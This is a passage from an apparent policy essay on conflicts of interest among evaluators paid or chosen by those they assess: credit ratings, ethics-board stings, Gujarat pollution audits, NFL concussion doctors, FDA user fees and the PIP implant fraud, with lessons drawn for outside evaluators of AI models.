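Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. They used to sell their ratings to investors, but in the 1970s the two largest agencies began charging the companies that issue bonds. Moody's switched a few years before Standard & Poor's (S&P), so for a time bond issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds. When only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower. S&P began charging issuers in 1974, and its ratings then rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. They rose only for bonds where S&P had more reason to be generous, because it could expect higher fees or because the bond was of lower quality.

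The evidence is historical, not experimental, and much else changed in the economy and in financial regulation during the 1970s. Higher ratings are also not necessarily less accurate, since S&P might have been too harsh before. The result is still fairly convincing because the higher ratings appeared where the conflict of interest was greatest. The effects of payment and choice are hard to separate here, because an issuer who pays for a rating can usually switch to another agency.

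Duflo and colleagues cite two other studies of ratings that fit this pattern. One compared an agency paid by issuers with an agency paid by investors, and found a wider gap between their ratings of the same companies when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. The other compared two teams within a single agency that rated bundled debts. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the business side, and the size of their disagreement predicted later downgrades.

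The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tried a more direct method in 2009. Before researchers in the United States test a medical product on people, an ethics board normally has to approve the plan, and some of these boards are businesses that charge for the review. GAO investigators invented a medical device company and a risky study of a gel for use in surgery, and submitted the plan to three commercial boards. Two rejected it and one approved it.

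One invented study cannot show how often such boards make mistakes. The GAO also did not run a matching test on unpaid or university boards, so the result does not show that payment caused the approval. Two of the three boards turned down a paying customer, which is some evidence that payment does not always corrupt a board's judgment. But a real company would have needed only one approval, and could have got it by applying to all three.

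Undercover tests can expose bad boards, and they might also show how AI evaluators behave when they think a client is real. Kalkar and colleagues suggest mixing simulated cases into the evaluators' ordinary work without telling them which cases are tests.

### How much a pass is worth

An example with invented numbers shows why both leniency and shopping matter to someone who sees only the final result. Suppose companies develop 800 safe products and 200 unsafe ones. A strict evaluator passes 95% of the safe products (760) and 20% of the unsafe ones (40), so a product that has passed has a 95% chance of being safe.

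If a lenient evaluator passes just as many of the safe products but 70% of the unsafe ones, 140 of its 900 passes go to unsafe products. A pass then means only an 84% chance of safety. A buyer who knew nothing about any evaluation would already have put the chance at 80%, so the buyer learns very little from the pass.

Shopping for evaluators weakens a pass even if every evaluator is strict. Suppose each company can try three strict evaluators whose errors are independent, and may report any pass. An unsafe product has a 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, chance of failing all three, so it has about a 49% chance of getting at least one pass. Nearly every safe product also gets at least one. A product with a reported pass then has about an 89% chance of being safe.

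| Arrangement | Safe products passed (of 800) | Unsafe products passed (of 200) | Chance that a passed product is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strict evaluator | 760 | 40 | 95% |
| One lenient evaluator | 760 | 140 | 84% |
| Any pass from three strict evaluators | 800 | 98 | 89% |

With ten strict evaluators to choose from, the figure falls to about 82%, hardly better than no evaluation.

Some of these passes are much weaker evidence of safety than the average suggests. A product that fails with two strict evaluators and passes with the third has only about a 7% chance of being safe, yet the company can truthfully say that a strict outside evaluator passed it. If the company had to publish all three results, and all three were passes, the product would have a more than 99% chance of being safe. Three evaluations can therefore be much better than one, or somewhat worse, depending on whether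 the company can hide the failures.

Companies have a fair reason to want a second opinion. The single strict evaluator wrongly fails 40 safe products, and shopping around gets nearly all of them passed, but it also lets through about 58 more unsafe ones. A gatekeeper who saw every result could correct the mistaken failures without having to accept the one favourable result the company preferred.

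These figures depend on how many products are safe to begin with. If only half were, a product that passed would have about an 83% chance of being safe with the strict evaluator and 58% with the lenient one, so leniency does more damage where unsafe products are common. It also matters whether evaluators make independent errors. Those who all use the same tests will tend to pass and fail the same products, so a company gains little by shopping around, but their agreement is also less reassuring. The problem arises wherever companies can choose who assesses them. Makers of medical devices in Europe can choose among private certifiers, and AI developers can usually choose among outside testers.

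The pass rates of 70% and 20% for unsafe products are not far from those in Gujarat. Under the old rules, about 56% of the repeat readings met the legal limits, while about 85% of the auditors' readings did. If the repeat readings were correct, the auditors must have passed at least 65% of the readings that should have failed. By the same calculation, they passed at least about 14% under the new rules. At most two in three reports of compliance could have been right under the old rules, and about nine in ten under the new ones.

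### Would reputation or liability do the job?

Concern for their reputation gives evaluators some reason to be accurate. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. But a plant that wanted a cheap, clean report had no use for such an auditor, so auditors could also benefit from a reputation for leniency. Duflo and colleagues expect reputation to work better in markets with only a few large evaluators, but they add that in the United States even very concentrated markets have not kept reports reliably accurate without a regulator watching.

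Reputation is probably a better check on AI evaluators than on pollution auditors in Gujarat. Few organizations evaluate AI, and researchers and journalists follow their work. Many of the people in these organizations also care about the result for its own sake, whereas Gujarat's auditors were doing routine work at low prices. But reputation can do little while an evaluator's mistakes stay hidden, as they did with credit ratings before 2008.

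The threat of losing a licence or facing a lawsuit may not make evaluators careful if they are unlikely to be caught. Gujarat's rules already required audit teams to renew their certification every two years and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose certification, and the regulator could then also void that auditor's reports on other plants. Auditors still filed false readings. The regulator believed the audits were useless and gave them little more than a formal review, so auditors had little reason to fear discovery.

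Liability does not really replace outside supervision, because somebody still has to redo enough of the work to find the errors. It may also do little about the kind of bias that Murrie and colleagues found, since experts who do not notice their own allegiance can hardly correct for it, however large the penalty. Liability can also make evaluators too strict. An evaluator who could be sued for passing an unsafe product, but never for failing a safe one, would have reason to fail almost everything. Liability would make most sense as an addition to repeat checks, with penalties for both unjustified passes and unjustified failures.

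### From factories and courtrooms to AI

The hardest objection is that evaluating an AI model is not much like auditing a factory's pollution. A pollution auditor measures a known substance with standard equipment and compares the reading with a legal limit. A second team can repeat the measurement ten days later to check whether the auditor was honest. Tests of what an AI model can do, or how it might misbehave, depend much more on the evaluator's choice of questions, tools and interpretation. If two evaluators disagree, it may be impossible to tell whether one was lenient or they measured different things. Kalkar and colleagues say that some questions still can't be answered with any reliable measurement, and that evaluators should admit this when asked one of them.

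This makes Gujarat's repeat readings difficult to copy, and the courtroom studies suggest that bias would be greater in AI evaluation than in chimney readings. The effect was stronger on the test that needed more judgment, and a lot of AI evaluation seems closer to that test. Unlike AI testing, though, the experiments on expert witnesses set up two opposing sides. An AI developer is usually the only party that hires anyone, so there is no opposing expert to expose a one-sided report. But there is also no rival client to make the evaluator feel part of a team, which might weaken the effect.

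Random assignment would also be harder with AI. More than 30 audit firms worked at the plants in the Gujarat trial each year, and any of them could take samples at a textile factory. AI has fewer qualified evaluators, with different specialities, and a new one may need months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues note that financial auditors also need time to learn a client's books, and suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year. An evaluator assigned for a fixed term of several years would not need the client's goodwill to keep the job, though friendships might form in that time.

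The percentages from Gujarat should not be applied to AI. Gujarat's auditing market was so corrupt that it had a lot of room to improve, and new rules would help less where evaluators already do careful work. The direction of the effect is more likely to carry over, because it also appears in an experiment with working experts and in the history of bond ratings, as well as in a randomized trial. These have little in common except that the evaluator had a reason to favour one party.

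Honest findings may still change less in AI than they did in Gujarat. The dirtiest plants there cleaned up because they had reason to fear a regulator that could cut off their power. In the three years of records that Duflo and colleagues examined, closure warnings and disconnections made up more than 70% of the regulator's actions against plants at over ten times the pollution limit, but less than 10% of its actions against plants less than 50% over the limit. Plants in this second group did not noticeably reduce their pollution. An AI developer that makes its own release decisions is more like them, because a bad finding may embarrass it without stopping the release.

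## Sports medicine: a neutral doctor who may not have the final word

On game day, an NFL club's own doctor decides whether a player who has hit his head goes back in, just as AI developers make their own release decisions. The league and the players' union, the NFL Players Association (NFLPA), have added outsiders who can stop the game, examine the player and argue with the doctor. How well this protects the player depends on what each outsider can do if the club's doctor gets it wrong.

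### A doctor with a patient and an employer

A team doctor owes a player the same care as any other patient, but the club hires and pays the doctor and can replace him. Most of the time this probably does little harm, since a quarterback with a serious brain injury can't help the club win. It becomes a problem when a player could finish a close game but doing so might harm his health, perhaps much later.

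The pressure on doctors was unusually visible on 9 October 2025, when Jaxson Dart, the New York Giants' rookie quarterback, was in the sideline medical tent for a concussion check. According to the Associated Press's *A peek inside the blue medical tent*, his coach, Brian Daboll, pulled back the flap and yelled to ask when it would be over, and a teammate barged in. Daboll later apologised to the doctor. Dart also disliked the delay and said that night that he was tired of these checks. A doctor's employer and patient may therefore both want the player cleared quickly.

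US college sport tries to protect the doctor with a rule. CSU's concussion protocol for college athletes (2025) cites a requirement that team physicians and athletic trainers have "unchallengeable autonomous authority" over treatment and return to activity. A coach cannot overrule the doctor under this rule, but it does not change who employs the doctor. The NFL also leaves the club's doctor in charge, but adds people from outside the club.

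### From the stadium booth to the medical tent

Under the October 2022 protocol, the process starts with two certified athletic trainers, called spotters, who watch from a booth above the field with access to replays. The NFL retains them and requires that they have at least ten years' experience and have not worked for an NFL team in the past five years. A neurotrauma consultant sits with them, in addition to the one on each sideline.

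If anyone in the booth sees a player stumble, look blank or clutch his head after a hit, they radio the club's doctor and the sideline consultant. The club's staff must radio back after examining him. If he returns to the field without that confirmation, the spotter calls a medical time-out. An official then stops the game, and the player normally misses at least one play while the medical staff examine him. The spotter, who does not work for the club, can force an examination but cannot decide its result.

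Coaches, teammates and referees can also trigger an examination by raising a concern. The staff first take away the player's helmet so that he cannot run back on. The club's doctor and the sideline consultant check for the no-go signs, ask him what happened and how he feels, and ask a standard set of memory questions. They also watch the video and test his neck, speech, balance and eye movements. If anything is abnormal or doubtful, he goes to the locker room for a longer examination. Under the protocol, no one may stop the consultant from running his own tests.

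The club's doctor then consults the others in private and decides. Both doctors must record the steps they took and their conclusions. The consultant's report goes to the league's chief medical officer and the union's medical director, so two people outside the club should learn of any serious disagreement, but only after the game.

The club has no financial control over the consultant. The Associated Press' *AP source* reports that the league and the union pay the consultants jointly. ESPN reports that either the league or the union can dismiss a consultant without the other's agreement.

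### The outside doctor who can block a later return

A player diagnosed with a concussion needs the independent neurological consultant's agreement before he can play again. The club must give the consultant the game-day reports, the team's injury reports and the results of the player's memory and thinking tests. The consultant can also watch video of the injury.

The club has more say in choosing this doctor than in choosing the one on the sideline. Each club designates at least one independent neurological consultant at the start of the league year, and the league's chief medical officer and the union's medical director must approve the choice. A club could still pick the acceptable candidate it thinks least likely to object. It is a little odd that the club helps choose the doctor who has a veto, while a league committee assigns the one who can only advise. The recovery rules also don't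 specify who pays the consultant or who can dismiss him.

A larger weakness is that the independent neurologist can veto a player's return only after a concussion diagnosis. If the club's doctor concludes on game day that a player has no concussion, no independent neurologist has to confirm that before the next game. Club staff must re-examine the player the next day, but they are the same people who made the first decision or their colleagues.

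### Tua Tagovailoa, September 2022

On 25 September 2022, a Buffalo Bills linebacker drew a penalty for hitting the Miami Dolphins' quarterback, Tua Tagovailoa, during a game. Tagovailoa fell on his back and then hit his head on the ground. According to the joint review that the NFL and the players' union later published, he grabbed his helmet, shook his head several times, took several steps, then stumbled and fell.

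The team at first announced a head injury. The club's doctor and the sideline consultant watched the video and examined Tagovailoa in the locker room, where he showed no signs of concussion and reported no symptoms. He had hurt his back and ankle earlier in the game, and he told the staff that he had aggravated the back injury and that this had made him stumble. The medical staff accepted his explanation. Neither the club's doctor nor the consultant examined his back during the concussion check. They relied on the earlier examination by other medical staff. After talking with the consultant, the club's doctor cleared Tagovailoa, who returned to the game after halftime.

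The club then changed its public account from a head injury to a back injury. Within hours, the union asked for an investigation. Allen Sills, the league's chief medical officer, told ESPN that Tagovailoa had a concussion evaluation every day until his next game, four days later in Cincinnati. In that game a tackler slung him to the turf, his head hit the ground, and his arms and hands locked in a fencing response, one of the protocol's signs of concussion. He left the field on a stretcher, and doctors diagnosed a concussion.

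The next day Miami's coach, Mike McDaniel, insisted that the club had followed the league's process and that an independent neurologist had cleared Tagovailoa to return against Buffalo. The neurologist had taken part, but under the protocol only the club's doctor could clear him. JC Tretter, the union's president, called the episode a failure in medical judgment.

On 1 October the union dismissed the consultant. Unnamed sources told ESPN that he had made "several mistakes", and *NFL, NFLPA agree to parameters of updated concussion protocols* cited unnamed sources who said he had misunderstood his role and been hostile to the investigators. The same day, the league and the union jointly announced that they had reached no conclusions about medical errors. According to *NFL, NFLPA agree to modify concussion protocols*, an NFL spokesman later said the league had never supported the dismissal,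 and Sills defended the "absolute integrity" of the people who had treated Tagovailoa.

The union had punished the adviser, although the club's own doctor had made the decision. Future consultants may well have concluded that it is safer to object. That could be useful when everyone else on the sideline wants the player back, but dismissing a doctor before the review had finished was a crude way to encourage it.

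Nobody has shown that Tagovailoa had a concussion on 25 September. The joint review found no signs or symptoms of one during the rest of that game or the following days, and the Associated Press noted at the time that any connection between the two injuries was unknown. The doctors may have been right to blame his back for the stumble that followed a blow to his head, but their method is easier to criticise because neither of them examined his back during the check.

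### What the review could judge

The league and the union finished their review on 8 October. They found that the medical staff had followed the protocol's steps, but that the outcome was "not what was intended when the Protocol was drafted".

The limits of such reviews help explain this awkward pair of findings. Under the *NFL Collective Bargaining Agreement*, the labour contract between the league and the players' union (NFLPA), each side appoints representatives to investigate complaints. They can interview witnesses and obtain game film and documents, and they have two weeks to report. If the sides cannot agree on whether there was a violation or on the penalty, an arbitrator examines the case. The arbitrator is not a doctor and may decide only whether someone knowingly and materially failed to follow a required step. He may not comment on the quality of the care or whether the doctors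 should have done more.

Under the agreement, a club can be fined up to $500,000 for its first violation of the protocol in a season, and must be fined at least $100,000 if there were aggravating circumstances. The minimum fine for a second violation is $250,000. These amounts have risen by 3% a year since 2022. A club that deliberately ignored the protocol to gain an advantage can also lose draft picks, which are rights to choose new players. All of these penalties are for missing a step, so a doctor who completes every step and then makes a poor judgment has not violated the protocol in this sense.

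In Tagovailoa's case, the review could therefore establish that the doctors watched the video, examined him and consulted each other, but not whether a careful neurologist would have let him return, which was the main issue in Tretter's complaint. The investigators' reports also remain confidential, so the public saw the two parties' joint statement but not the evidence behind it.

There are decent reasons to keep an arbitrator without medical training away from medical judgments, especially once the outcome is known. Doctors who feared a fine for every mistake might also keep healthy players out. But a panel of neurologists could still review a random sample of decisions, including ones where nothing went wrong, and report how many it would have made differently, without needing to fine anyone. The joint review of one notorious case is a poor substitute, because nobody asks for an investigation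 when a doubtful return goes well.

### Taking the cause of a stumble out of the argument

The rule that let Tagovailoa return was fairly new. According to the NFL Physicians Society's *2018 NFL Concussion Protocol* (2018), the league changed its game-day rules that year so that "gross motor instability" no longer automatically kept a player out, and the sideline medical staff had to judge each case. By August 2022, the sign kept a player out only if they could rule out an orthopedic cause. Read literally, this wording favoured a return in cases of doubt, because a player who stumbled could go back in if the doctors could not exclude a back problem as the cause.

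The October 2022 amendment replaced this sign with ataxia. The protocol's list of no-go signs does not mention a cause, but under the joint statement, only ataxia "caused by a neurological issue" counts. A doctor who was certain that a back problem had made a player unsteady could presumably still decline to diagnose ataxia, although early reports suggested that doctors would no longer judge why a player was unsteady.

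The amendment let any one doctor settle the matter, and AANS Neurosurgeon explains that nobody can reverse a diagnosis of ataxia during the game. Sills said that the new rules would have kept Tagovailoa out against Buffalo. He is probably right if doctors now treat any stumble after a blow to the head as neurological. The wording alone does not guarantee that they will, because both doctors who examined Tagovailoa had apparently accepted the back injury as the cause of his stumble.

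The first player to leave a game under the new rule was Teddy Bridgewater, the quarterback who had replaced Tagovailoa in Cincinnati. According to NBC Sports' *NFL concussion protocol explained*, he passed his concussion test but could not return because he had shown signs of ataxia. A rule with less discretion will sometimes remove a healthy player. That seems acceptable, since missing part of one game is less serious than the brain injury a player could suffer if wrongly allowed to return.

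The rule helps only when a concussion produces visible signs. At a briefing ten days after the amendment, the NFL (2022) acknowledged that most concussions produce no obvious sign on video. Diagnosis still depends heavily on imprecise tests and players' own reports, and a player who wants to go back in has a reason to leave out symptoms.

### Should the club's doctor treat the players at all?

In a 2016 study funded by the players' union, researchers at Harvard University proposed splitting the team doctor's job in two. A committee representing both the league and the union would appoint one group of doctors to treat the players and tell the club what each player was fit to do. A separate group would advise the club on business decisions, such as whether to sign a player with an old knee injury. The league rejected the plan as impractical and disputed that the existing arrangement compromised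 players' care.

A conflict of interest does not prove that any doctor gave bad care. But a team doctor, like the forensic experts in Murrie and colleagues' experiment, may favour his employer without noticing, so his sincere belief that he puts his patients first is weak evidence that he does. Under the Harvard plan, the treating doctors would still see the players all season, which is the main advantage of club doctors, but would no longer depend on the club for their jobs.

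The plan would have left some pressures in place. The player would still want to play, and a coach could still shout into the tent. The clubs also own the league, so half of the appointing committee would indirectly represent the people the plan was meant to keep at a distance.

### Rugby's independent consultants and boxing's ringside doctors

Professional rugby union uses an outside doctor much as the NFL's recovery rules do. From July 2022, World Rugby, the sport's governing body, barred elite players from returning within a week of a concussion and required an independent concussion consultant to approve any return. Players with a history of concussion, or with obvious signs of one during the match, had to stay out for at least 12 days.

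Ireland's captain, Johnny Sexton, soon tested these rules. He left a match in New Zealand on 2 July 2022 for a head injury assessment, did not return, and played against the same opponents a week later. Ireland's coaches pointed out that he had passed the two later assessments required. Critics argued that the first warning should have been enough to keep him out. As in Tagovailoa's case, the dispute was mostly about what counts as a concussion. A minimum absence protects only players who have been diagnosed, so clubs and national teams have most to gain from a finding that a player has no concussion.

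Public authorities are more directly involved in American professional boxing, where state athletic commissions license the fighters and supervise the fights. Federal law requires a doctor to examine each boxer before the fight and certify whether he is fit, and a doctor must be at ringside throughout. The commission's doctors do not work for either boxer. Some states let the ringside doctor stop a fight, while in others he advises the referee, who decides. Commissions can also suspend a boxer after a knockout, and other states generally have to respect a medical suspension.

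So a boxing doctor can have the power that the NFL's sideline consultant lacks. It probably helps that boxing has no permanent clubs with their own medical staffs, which meant less authority had to be taken from existing doctors. State commissions also face temptation, since some states tax ticket sales and want to attract big fights, but the doctor does not owe his job to the boxer's manager.

### What the 2025 season can show

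The league's figures for 2025 suggest that doctors are examining players more often. The NFL's *2025 Season Key Takeaways* (2026) reports 26 medical time-outs and a record 538 concussion evaluations during games. Front Office Sports' *As Concussions Rise, NFL Shifts Focus to Face Masks* (2026) counts 168 concussions in games, up 30% from 129 the year before. Much of the rise came from a new kickoff format that produced 1,157 more returns. Concussions on kickoffs rose from 8 to 35, which would account for 27 of the 39 additional concussions if the two sources cover the same games.

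These figures are not comparable with totals for earlier years that include practices and preseason games. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported 182 concussions in 2024 on that broader count, down from 219 in 2023 and a peak of 281 in 2017.

Neither set of figures shows whether doctors made the right decisions. A record number of evaluations could mean that spotters have become more cautious, that players took more blows to the head, or both. It would be more useful to know how many players doctors cleared during a game and then diagnosed with a concussion in the following days, and how often a club's doctor overruled the consultant. The league's season summary includes neither number, although the consultants' reports should contain at least some of this information.

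The Dart case shows how the league enforces the process. Two days after the game, it sent all 32 clubs a memo saying that only medical staff essential to the player's care may be present at an examination (quoted in Bachar, 2025, *NFL Sends Teams Concussion Protocol Memo amid Review of Jaxson Dart, Giants*). According to NBC Sports, the league also warned in the memo that deliberate interference with an examination counts as a violation. It eventually fined the Giants $200,000, Daboll $100,000 and the teammate, Cam Skattebo, $15,000. Newsday's *Giants fined $315,000 for interfering with Jaxson Dart concussion exam* reports that the joint review found that the medical staff had followed every step and that the intrusion had "no actual impact" on the examination. The fines were for conduct that anyone on the sideline could see. Such a review would not detect quieter pressure, such as a doctor's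 worry about his next contract.

### The six questions, answered for football

| Question | Club's doctor | Sideline consultant | Independent neurological consultant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints? | Club | League committee, in consultation with the union | Club, with league and union approval |
| Who pays? | Club | League and union jointly | Recovery rules leave this open |
| Who can dismiss? | Club | League or union, each acting alone | Recovery rules leave this open |
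| Who controls access? | Club | Protocol guarantees a place in the examination | Protocol guarantees an examination, reports and video |
| Who controls publication? | Club, through its injury announcements | League and union, which receive his report | Club, through its injury announcements |
| To whom does the doctor answer? | Club, and the player as a patient | League and union | Chiefly the league and union, which approve him |

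The sideline consultant is the most independent of the three. The club doesn't choose him, pay him or decide whether he keeps his job, and it can't keep him out of the medical tent. The union can dismiss a consultant even when the league would keep him, as it did in 2022.

The weak point for all three doctors is how little is published. The public learns what the club announces about an injury and, occasionally, what the league and union agree to publish after a complaint. Few outsiders can tell whether a consultant supported a decision, objected to it or was never asked.

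The obvious reform would be to give the sideline consultant the veto that the independent neurological consultant already has. A player could then return to a game only if the sideline consultant and the club's doctor both agreed. This would help when only the sideline consultant had doubts. It would probably not have stopped Tagovailoa from returning against Buffalo, because there is no sign that the sideline consultant objected.

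## Drug approval: a regulator funded by the companies it reviews

A drug company cannot overrule the FDA the way an NFL club's doctor can overrule the sideline consultant. The agency both evaluates new drugs and decides whether they can be sold, and selling one in the United States without its approval is, with few exceptions, a federal crime. The government can seize the product and prosecute the sellers. But drug companies pay for most of the FDA's drug reviews, and the President chooses the agency's head, so its reviewers could face pressure from either.

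### How the FDA reaches a decision

The company runs and pays for the trials, but the FDA has more control over the evidence than the hypothetical reviewer who saw only three of a company's five trials. A company must send the agency its plans before testing a new drug on people in the United States, so the agency normally knows which trials took place there. The company must also submit unfavourable results, and FDA staff can inspect trial sites and factories.

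After the trials, the company applies for approval. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024), FDA specialists in each field write separate assessments before the agency decides. The statisticians usually receive data on individual patients as well as the company's summary. They can rerun the analysis, leave out a doubtful trial site, or check whether the result depends on how the company treated patients who dropped out. They can't recover data that nobody collected, but the FDA can refuse approval until the company runs another trial.

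*Special FDA designations for drug development* divides the review into three steps. Reviewers first consider how serious the disease is and what treatments already exist. They then weigh the drug's benefits against its risks, including uncertainty from missing data and about patients the trials did not include. Finally, they consider how to manage the remaining risks, and may require a special program to monitor side effects.

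For a difficult application, the FDA may ask a committee of outside experts to discuss the evidence and take a non-binding vote. In November 2020, one such committee considered whether a single favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, worked. Ten members voted no and one was undecided. The FDA still approved the drug the following June, reasoning that the drug cleared a protein from the brain and that this was reasonably likely to help patients. Because the committee had voted in public, people could see that the agency had gone against its advice, whereas an NFL consultant's objection stays in a confidential report.

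If the FDA completes a review cycle and cannot approve the application in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter. The FDA says the reason is most often a problem with safety, effectiveness or manufacturing. The letter may recommend ways to fix the problem. The company cannot yet sell the drug, but it can apply again.

### What companies get for their fees

Before 1992, taxpayers paid for drug reviews, and companies and patients complained that the reviews took too long. That year, the Prescription Drug User Fee Act let the FDA charge companies and use the money to hire more reviewers. In return, the agency promised to meet goals for how quickly it would decide. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to figures quoted in KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

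Fees from drug companies covered 7% of the drug-review program's costs in the 1993 financial year and 75% in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service. In the year that ended in September 2025, they covered 77%, or about $1.36 billion of $1.76 billion, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*.

RAPS's *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees* reports a 2025 fee of $4.3 million for an application that needs clinical data, plus just over $400,000 a year for each approved product. A company owes the application fee when it applies, whatever the agency later decides. The money goes into a common pool, and agency managers assign the reviewers. A company that dislikes its reviewers cannot seek approval from another US regulator.

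The annual fee probably gives the FDA little reason to approve more drugs, even though companies pay it only for approved products. The law fixes the total that the agency should raise each year, and the agency sets individual fees to reach that total, so one more approved product mostly reduces the fee for the others. Many applicants also pay nothing to apply, because the law exempts most drugs for rare diseases and some small companies' first applications. About 43% of applications in 2025 were free by the FDA's count, which treats an application without clinical data as half an application. *What is PDUFA*, from the trade publication Bio.News, claims that the fee has no bearing on the outcome of a review. Bio.News represents the industry, but its claim seems right for any single application.

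The industry as a whole has more influence. The fee law expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA and industry representatives negotiate the agency's goals. Patients' groups and academics can comment, but Congress has generally accepted the negotiated terms unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service. If Congress doesn't renew the current law before it expires on 30 September 2027, the FDA will lose its authority to collect the fees, as the industry's lobby group BIO (2026) points out.

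An agency that gets three quarters of its review budget from the companies it reviews cannot easily leave the negotiations. The companies cannot either, because a shortage of reviewers would delay their drugs. The two sides negotiate over speed, staffing and procedures, not over which drugs to approve. The companies' influence on approvals is therefore indirect, but it may still matter if the agreed procedures leave reviewers too little time to look into their doubts.

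Congress tried to limit the dependence on fees. The FDA may spend the fees only if it also spends a minimum amount of public money on drug reviews. In 2025 the minimum was $288 million, and the agency spent $399 million. The minimum is the 1997 amount adjusted for inflation, so it protects the old public contribution but doesn't stop the industry's share from growing. The Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026) found that, across the whole agency, public funding rose by about 2% between 2021 and 2026 while fee revenue rose by more than 30%.

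### Do deadlines lead to unsafe approvals?

In 2008 the FDA's goal was to decide on 90% of new drugs within 10 months, or six months for priority drugs. No law required it to meet the goal. A complete response letter, which declines to approve an application in its current form, counted as a decision, so in principle reviewers who ran out of time could refuse approval and still meet the goal.

That year a study by Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine* suggested the deadlines were harming patients. It found that 14% of drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3% of other drugs. A severe problem meant that the drug left the market or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label. CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety* lists Vioxx among the drugs approved close to a deadline.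 Vioxx, a painkiller, was withdrawn in 2004 for increasing the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

The FDA said it could not reproduce the numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of its drug center, said the vast majority of new drugs were approved at or just before the deadline, as Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported. Janet Woodcock, who headed the center, told CTV News that the agency "won't approve a drug if we are not ready" and could always refuse.

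Daniel Carpenter, a professor of government at Harvard, then rechecked the data. He admitted that the study had omitted four or five black box warnings, but said many more were missing from the FDA's own records. In the reanalysis, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline had severe problems, compared with 5% of 226 others (KFF Health News, *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*).

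Those percentages represent only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. Such a gap would rarely arise by chance, but with so few cases, a few errors can change it noticeably. Only 28% of the drugs in the reanalysis counted as near a deadline, which is hard to reconcile with Throckmorton's "vast majority", so the two sides were probably counting differently. Reviewers may also finish easy applications early and use all the available time on drugs that worry them. Those drugs would be more likely to have problems later even if nobody had rushed.

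In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) tried to deal with this problem by comparing similar drugs over a longer period. They again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that drugs approved then had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Evidence from advisory committees suggested to them that the last stage of a review, when staff settle the wording of the label and the plan for managing risks, might suffer most.

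In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that the 2012 study had left out obvious differences between the drugs and contained clear errors. In their corrected data, the link between time pressure and safety problems was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so he was not a disinterested critic, but Carpenter was also defending his own earlier work.

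Newer evidence avoids some of this dispute because it does not rely on the FDA's formal deadlines. Cohen, Gurun and Li found in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (2021) that regulators around the world approve more drugs in December, at the end of each month and just before major national holidays. Drugs approved in these surges were associated with more hospitalizations, life-threatening incidents and deaths. The December surges alone account for about 20% of approvals, according to NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020).

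A drug does not become riskier because Christmas is near, although officials could still be leaving their hardest decisions until the end of the year. This study makes it more plausible that haste causes harm. It also makes it less plausible that user fees are the main reason for the haste, since regulators seem to hurry even without a formal target. A count of safety problems cannot show whether deadlines do more harm than good. Carpenter and colleagues accept that faster decisions might be worth the harm, because patients also suffer while they wait for a good drug.

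### European medical devices and the PIP fraud

In Europe's system for medical devices, companies have much more control over the evaluator. Most devices go on sale there without a government agency's approval. For all but the lowest-risk ones, the manufacturer needs a certificate from a "notified body", usually a private company that a national authority has judged competent. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, which makes it a commissioned evaluator. It is also a gatekeeper, because the device cannot legally go on sale without the certificate.

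Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, chose the German inspection body TÜV Rheinland, which reviewed the implants' design documents and PIP's quality-control system under the European rules of the time. TÜV Rheinland visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, according to the European Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*. It did not examine PIP's business records or have any implants tested.

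PIP was filling many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its documents, and its staff hid the evidence before inspectors arrived. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported that the implants ruptured unusually often. By then about 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. A French court sentenced the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison in 2013.

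The courts found it harder to decide whether TÜV Rheinland owed the women compensation. The company maintained that PIP had deceived it too. The European court ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or look at business records, but had to take all necessary steps if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. It left compensation to national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected the claim in the *Schmitt* case later in 2017, but held in another case in 2020 that a certifier could in principle be liable to patients. French courts contradicted one another for years, and in 2021 the Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

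Ten years after the fraud came to light, it was still uncertain what a careless certifier would have to pay, which makes liability a weak deterrent. Liability is also limited because a certifier that does everything the rules require can miss the fraud and still have a good defence.

A neutral evaluator would probably have missed the fraud too if it had announced its visits and mostly read documents. The case is therefore stronger evidence for surprise inspections and product tests than for changing who pays. But the two are connected, because a certifier that wants to keep a client has little reason to arrive unannounced, even though the rules already allowed TÜV Rheinland to do so. FDA inspectors, whom PIP had not chosen, visited its factory in 2000 and criticised how it made saline implants, but they did not find the fraud in its silicone implants.

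Stricter European rules took effect in May 2021. Certifiers must now make at least one surprise visit every five years and test samples of some products. A manufacturer may not apply to two certifiers at once for the same assessment, and must tell a new certifier about any earlier refusal. This makes it harder to hide a failure and report only a pass. Manufacturers still choose and pay their certifiers.

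### Staff cuts and a change of leadership

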